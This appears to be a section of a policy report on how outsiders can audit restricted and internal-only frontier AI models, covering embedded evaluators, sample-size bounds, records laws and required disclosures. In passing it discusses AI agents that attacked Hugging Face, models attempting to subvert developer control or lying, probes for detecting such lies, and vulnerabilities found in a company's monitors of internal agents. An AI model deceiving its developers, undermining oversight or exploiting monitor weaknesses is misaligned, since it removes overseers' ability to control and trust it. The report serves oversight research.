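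METR has been unusually open about how these pressures affect its work. It writes in the *Frontier Risk Report* that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit option and its reluctance to contest redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR wrote that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions in both reports.

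These admissions suggest the direction of the effect but not its size. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, so its criticisms deserve somewhat more weight than its reassurances. METR's favourable remarks about companies' cooperation may be accurate, but they are easier to explain as an attempt to please than its statement that Anthropic may have crossed a warning threshold.

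### Auditing without a standard

Embedded evaluators have no equivalent of the established rules that accountants use to check a company's books. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. That could solve the staffing problem, but Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so having more evaluators would not necessarily make evaluation more independent.

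Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators at OpenAI, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. There is also no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If Cotra is right, even complete access would not produce a simple pass or fail, and publishing a judgement without the evidence is especially harmful because other researchers can't help to improve the methods. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, similarly said in remarks reported by EconoTimes that access has to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

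As a partial answer, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute each one. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI tests four such claims, including that models have not tried to undermine their developers' control during internal use.

A claim that something never happened is hard to verify from a sample. Suppose evaluators read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and find no attempts at subversion. They can be 95% confident that attempts occur in fewer than about 0.1% of runs. If the company runs a million agents a month, that still allows for up to about 1,000 attempts a month. The calculation assumes that the evaluators would recognise an attempt. Another of the pilot's claims is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If that claim is false, the absence of known attempts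 is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

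## How well each method transfers to restricted and internal-only frontier models

Researchers developed paired tests, sock-puppet audits and most analyses of outcome data for systems that make decisions about the public. Frontier models in restricted or internal-only deployment often do other work, such as finding software flaws or writing the code for the next model. To use the same methods on these models, an auditor needs a substitute for the applicants, users or court records that earlier studies relied on, and sometimes there isn't one.

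### Posing as an applicant or user

Paired tests and sock-puppet audits need a way for outsiders to interact with the system, as job applicants do when they submit a CV to a hiring filter.

In restricted deployment, approved customers can query the model directly, so they could run excellent paired tests. The public may also use the model through a customer's product. If an approved bank used it to assess loan applications, outsiders could send the bank matched applications without asking the developer. The results would reflect the bank's whole process rather than the model alone, and the outsiders might not know which model the bank was using.

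The customer's contract may rule out such a test. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to its partners for cybersecurity work only, so a partner that tested it for bias in hiring would have exceeded the permitted use. A customer that published an embarrassing result might lose access. The customer can also use the model only with the developer's safeguards and usage limits in place. In their paper on evaluators' access, Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits can leave testers with too few results to reach statistical significance.

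A sock-puppet audit is harder, because it needs several accounts that seem to belong to different people, and the developer has checked who its customers are. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, lists compromised credentials among seven security risks of outside evaluation. A researcher who borrowed a customer's login would look much like an intruder. The developer could agree to a set of test accounts, but it would then know which accounts were being used for the audit and could treat them better than others.

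Outsiders normally have no contact with a model that is deployed only internally. If a developer used an unreleased model to screen its own job applicants, outsiders could run a paired test, but the test would not show whether the model sabotages code. Hugging Face also encountered an unreleased OpenAI model in July, when agents attacked the company, but auditors cannot plan an audit around such an incident.

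Testing the developer's public models instead is a weak substitute. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the next internal systems to be more capable than anything on the market, and argue that outsiders cannot confidently infer their risks from public evidence. This is clearest for abilities that the public models lack. A public model that had mostly the same training as the internal one could still reveal some habits that the two share, if the developer says which models are related.

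### Logs without identifiable victims

To use outcome data, an auditor needs logged events and a way to identify the people affected. ProPublica could study COMPAS because each score belonged to a named defendant whose later arrests appeared in public records.

A restricted model can produce similar data. If the bank in the earlier example stored the model's assessments alongside its customers' repayments, an auditor could analyse them like any other credit scores, although, as usual, there would be no repayment data for rejected applicants.

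A developer that uses a model in-house may have millions of transcripts, but few will involve an identifiable victim. If an agent leaves a subtle flaw in the code that trains the company's next model, the harm might appear months later and fall on the new model's users. They would not know that the agent existed, and an auditor who compared error rates between groups of users would not trace the harm back to it.

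The selective labels problem also arises inside the company if staff investigate only the transcripts that monitoring software flags. To estimate how many incidents the software missed, they would have to investigate a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

### Why records laws reach so little

Freedom-of-information laws apply to public bodies, but the leading frontier developers are private companies. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers data from large platforms and search engines, not transcripts of a developer's internal research. People can ask a developer for their own personal data, but someone harmed by an internal model would rarely know to ask.

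An outsider could instead ask a government for what a developer has told it, such as the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers must send to California under SB 53. But the law (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) exempts reports of these assessments from the state's public records act, along with reports of critical safety incidents and reports from whistleblowers. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that legislators amended the bill to remove risk assessments of internal models from its public disclosure requirements and make the summaries confidential.

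Some serious events don't produce a report. SB 53 counts a theft of model weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting.

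Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California to publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 defines deploying as making a model available to a third party, so selling access to a few chosen customers seems to count. The developer does not have to publish this report for a model that it keeps in-house or shares mainly so that others can evaluate it.

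The federal Freedom of Information Act has nine exemptions, including one for national security and one for confidential business information, according to the *Freedom of Information Act* page of the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The business exemption, Exemption 4, also covers trade secrets, and the *Argus Leader* decision made it easier for agencies to use. It would therefore probably protect test results that a developer gave an agency in confidence.

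A lawsuit is testing how much the public can learn about the federal government's pre-release framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text in August 2026 and sued on September 1. Two weeks later, the government had released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) writes for the nonprofit that the executive branch is now choosing which customers get access to new models.

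Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record. Despite an agreement in September, the administration declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it withheld:

| Record | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
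| The framework itself | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity law; internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners may have early access | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

The government argued that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists. For paired testing, an outsider needs to know who the approved customers are to ask one to run a test. If neither the developer nor the customers disclose their identities, a records request is unlikely to reveal them. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions, so the government may still have to release some of these records.

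Records requests to public bodies that use a restricted model may be more productive. An agency would at least hold its own contract, and perhaps records of what the model did. The same exemptions could apply, but the agency might have more difficulty arguing that every page about its own use is a trade secret.

### Ruling out rare harms

Many of the harms people fear from frontier models would be rare, so an auditor may examine many cases without finding any harm. The model could still fail at a low rate, and the auditor can calculate an upper bound on that rate.

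Suppose the model fails at a true rate p, and the auditor checks n independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is reached when pn is about 3:

p ≈ 3/n

An auditor needs about 300,000 cases without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. If one of those cases failed, the upper bound would rise to about 4.7 divided by the number of cases, or 1 in 63,000. The auditor would then need about 474,000 cases in total, with no other failure, to bring the bound back to 1 in 100,000.

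The sizes of some earlier data sets show which methods could supply that many cases. The last column gives the bound if an auditor had looked for a particular failure, found none, and could treat every case as independent.

| Data set | Cases | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 | 1 in 430 |
| Job applications sent by Kline and colleagues | 83,643 | 1 in 28,000 |
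| ChatGPT conversations in the copyright case | 20 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Even one of the largest correspondence studies is too small to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000. Company logs are big enough, but no team of people can read millions of conversations, so software has to screen them. If the software catches only half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n and the auditor needs 600,000 clean cases. The auditor also has to estimate what share of failures the software misses, for example by planting known failures among the transcripts.

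The cases may not be independent either. Suppose a company has 300,000 agent transcripts from 3,000 projects, with 100 agents on each. If the agents on a project share instructions and copy one another, they may all misbehave or all behave. The auditor then has closer to 3,000 observations, and the bound is 1 in 1,000. Counting the agents that attacked Hugging Face as hundreds of separate failures would likewise be a mistake.

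### Abilities nobody has tried to use

The n in the formula is the number of chances the model had to fail, which can be far smaller than the number of transcripts. Suppose one request in a million asks for help with a dangerous biological technique. A log of 300,000 requests has about a 26% chance of containing at least one such request. If it contains none, the auditor has no direct evidence of how the model would respond to one.

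If staff use a model only for coding, months of logs might not reveal whether it can help someone make a pathogen. Someone who stole the model might still find out. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable security threat because someone might steal them.

A failed attempt in the logs isn't very reassuring either, because a determined attacker might succeed by giving the model better tools, retraining it slightly or trying a hundred times. Evaluators use the same methods to bring out a model's full abilities, but this takes time. Charnock and colleagues' paper on evaluators' access notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

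A single verified success is enough to show that a model has an ability, which in one respect makes testing for an ability easier than measuring a rare failure. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because the testers may have failed to bring it out. In both cases, someone has to query the model.

### When more data can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested how far an auditor can compensate for limited access with more data or computing power. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network they trained to audit another model. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many parameters it had, which was their measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

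For fairness, the probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) with a wide range of gaps, and let the probe use between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With larger probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from the outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them needs little else.

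The results were very different when the researchers simulated a dishonest developer. They trained another 1,500 classifiers, and the simulated developer answered some queries with the classifier's response to a different input. The researchers chose that input to be as close as possible to the real one while making the classifier give the opposite answer with similar confidence.

The researchers scored the probe by AUROC, the chance that it would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With access to only the classifier's final answers, the probe scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. On average, access to the raw number behind each answer added 0.08, the layer of internal values nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The average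 with all of the internals visible was only about 0.69, though the best combinations did better.

If a dishonest company can plausibly fake each answer, getting more answers does not make up for lacking access to the model's internals. An auditor without that access would need some other protection, such as a cryptographic proof or an independent source to check the answers against.

Lie detection in language models fell between these two cases. More data could make up for most of the missing access to a model's internals. The researchers used four open-weight models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, and trained the probe on replies in which the model was honest or lied on instruction. With 3,000 transcripts and no internals, the probe scored 0.90. With one layer of internal values, it scored 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000.

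But the probe was much worse at detecting kinds of lie absent from its training data. Even with full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure chose an answer it would not normally give, the probe performed close to chance on two of the models. This is a serious problem for auditing internal agents, because nobody has a labelled collection of the lies a new model might tell.

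The exact figures probably won't carry over to frontier models, since the classifiers had only five inputs. The fairness result is the most likely to hold, because the argument about averages doesn't depend on model size. An approved customer of a restricted model could therefore run a good fairness audit using only a large number of queries. However, even the auditor with the least access in these experiments could see a model's answers. An outsider may have no answers from an internal-only model to analyse, and more computing power would not help.

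### What developers could be made to disclose

Outsiders who can't get queries or transcripts could still learn useful facts if developers had to report them. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. They would start with four:

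- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public models
- what safeguards the company has in place
- which worrying behaviours it monitors, and how it plans to respond to them
- what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how

A company that described how its internal and public models differ would at least reveal that a more capable model existed, which a regulator might not otherwise know. Developers can apparently do this without serious harm to themselves, since Anthropic published detailed test results for Mythos Preview without making the model generally available. But a company might resist disclosing a model months before it wanted customers and competitors to know about it.

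The share of changes that experts review seems the most useful of the four, because a company can't easily answer with generalities. If the share fell from 90% to 40% in three months, a regulator would know what to ask next. A company could still inflate the figure by counting changes that an engineer approved in a few seconds. Charnock and colleagues therefore also ask for the review methods, and suggest that a later version could include the number of defects found.

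A description of safeguards is weaker evidence than a test of them, because it doesn't show whether they work. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A written account of those systems would probably not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

Charnock and colleagues also want companies to report how much of their internal computing goes to internal models, but do not list this among their priorities. The figure would help outsiders judge how quickly AI is taking over AI research, but publishing it could prompt competitors to speed up their own work. Since a faster race could harm the public, this is a better reason for secrecy than a company's embarrassment, and a good case for giving the figure only to regulators.

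They propose a broad public report, with sensitive details going only to regulators and trusted evaluators. Companies would update it every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. Delaney and colleagues similarly recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house. The report would include an argument for why that use is safe. Stix and colleagues would have companies share a document like a system card with selected government agencies before internal use begins. They suggest that governments could offer energy or better security in return, which might encourage companies to cooperate where the law doesn't require it.

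Existing laws don't guarantee these disclosures. SB 53 doesn't specify which facts about internal use a developer's summaries must contain, and the developer can replace the quarterly schedule with another reasonable one. If the AI Act covers the model, the European Commission could formally request the same facts. Facts disclosed in either way wouldn't necessarily be published.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. This is a little optimistic, since the record matters only if someone discovers the truth. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith, but the maximum penalty is $1 million, after an amendment cut it from $10 million.

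Regulators would do best to ask for facts that can be checked against records, such as dates, counts and the names of model versions. An employee or an embedded evaluator could show that a company had misreported one of these, while a claim to have strong safeguards is difficult to disprove. Protecting employees is therefore important too, and METR argues for much stronger whistleblower protections so that the public can trust companies' promises.

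Disclosure rules may lead companies to look less hard for unfavourable findings, because they would have to publish them. Confidential reporting reduces this problem but leaves the public dependent on the regulator. Requiring companies to run certain checks, and to report that they ran them, would reduce the problem further.

### Matching methods to questions

The best method depends on whether an auditor is worried about harm to users, a dangerous ability, or misbehaviour by agents inside the company. Where a cell in the table mentions neither restricted nor internal-only deployment, the assessment applies to both.

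| Method | Harm to users | Dangerous capability | Misbehaviour inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | Restricted: good, through a customer or its product. Internal-only: almost never possible | Poor, because they compare how a model treats similar cases | Not useful |
| Sock-puppet audits | Restricted: difficult without the developer's consent. Internal-only: impossible | Poor, because ordinary use rarely tests a model's limits | Not useful |
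| Outcome data and transcripts | Restricted: good if customers record results. Internal-only: few identifiable victims | Can reveal abilities that someone has used, but not rule out others | Good for common misbehaviour; weak if it is rare or well hidden |
| Records requests | Restricted: some value if a public body is a customer. Internal-only: very little | Very little, because of exemptions | Very little, because of exemptions |
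| Required disclosures | Useful for finding out how companies use a model | Can reveal that a more capable model exists | Useful for review rates and incidents, but hard to verify |
| Company measurements ordered by a regulator | Good with a fixed metric and outside checks | Moderate, because the company may not test hard enough | Moderate, because the company investigates itself |
| Direct inspection by a regulator | Good, if the law covers the model | Good with enough time and access to the version staff use | Good only if inspectors also get transcripts |
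| Embedded evaluators | Good if the agreement covers it | Good if they can query the model | Probably the best available, but dependent on the company's cooperation |
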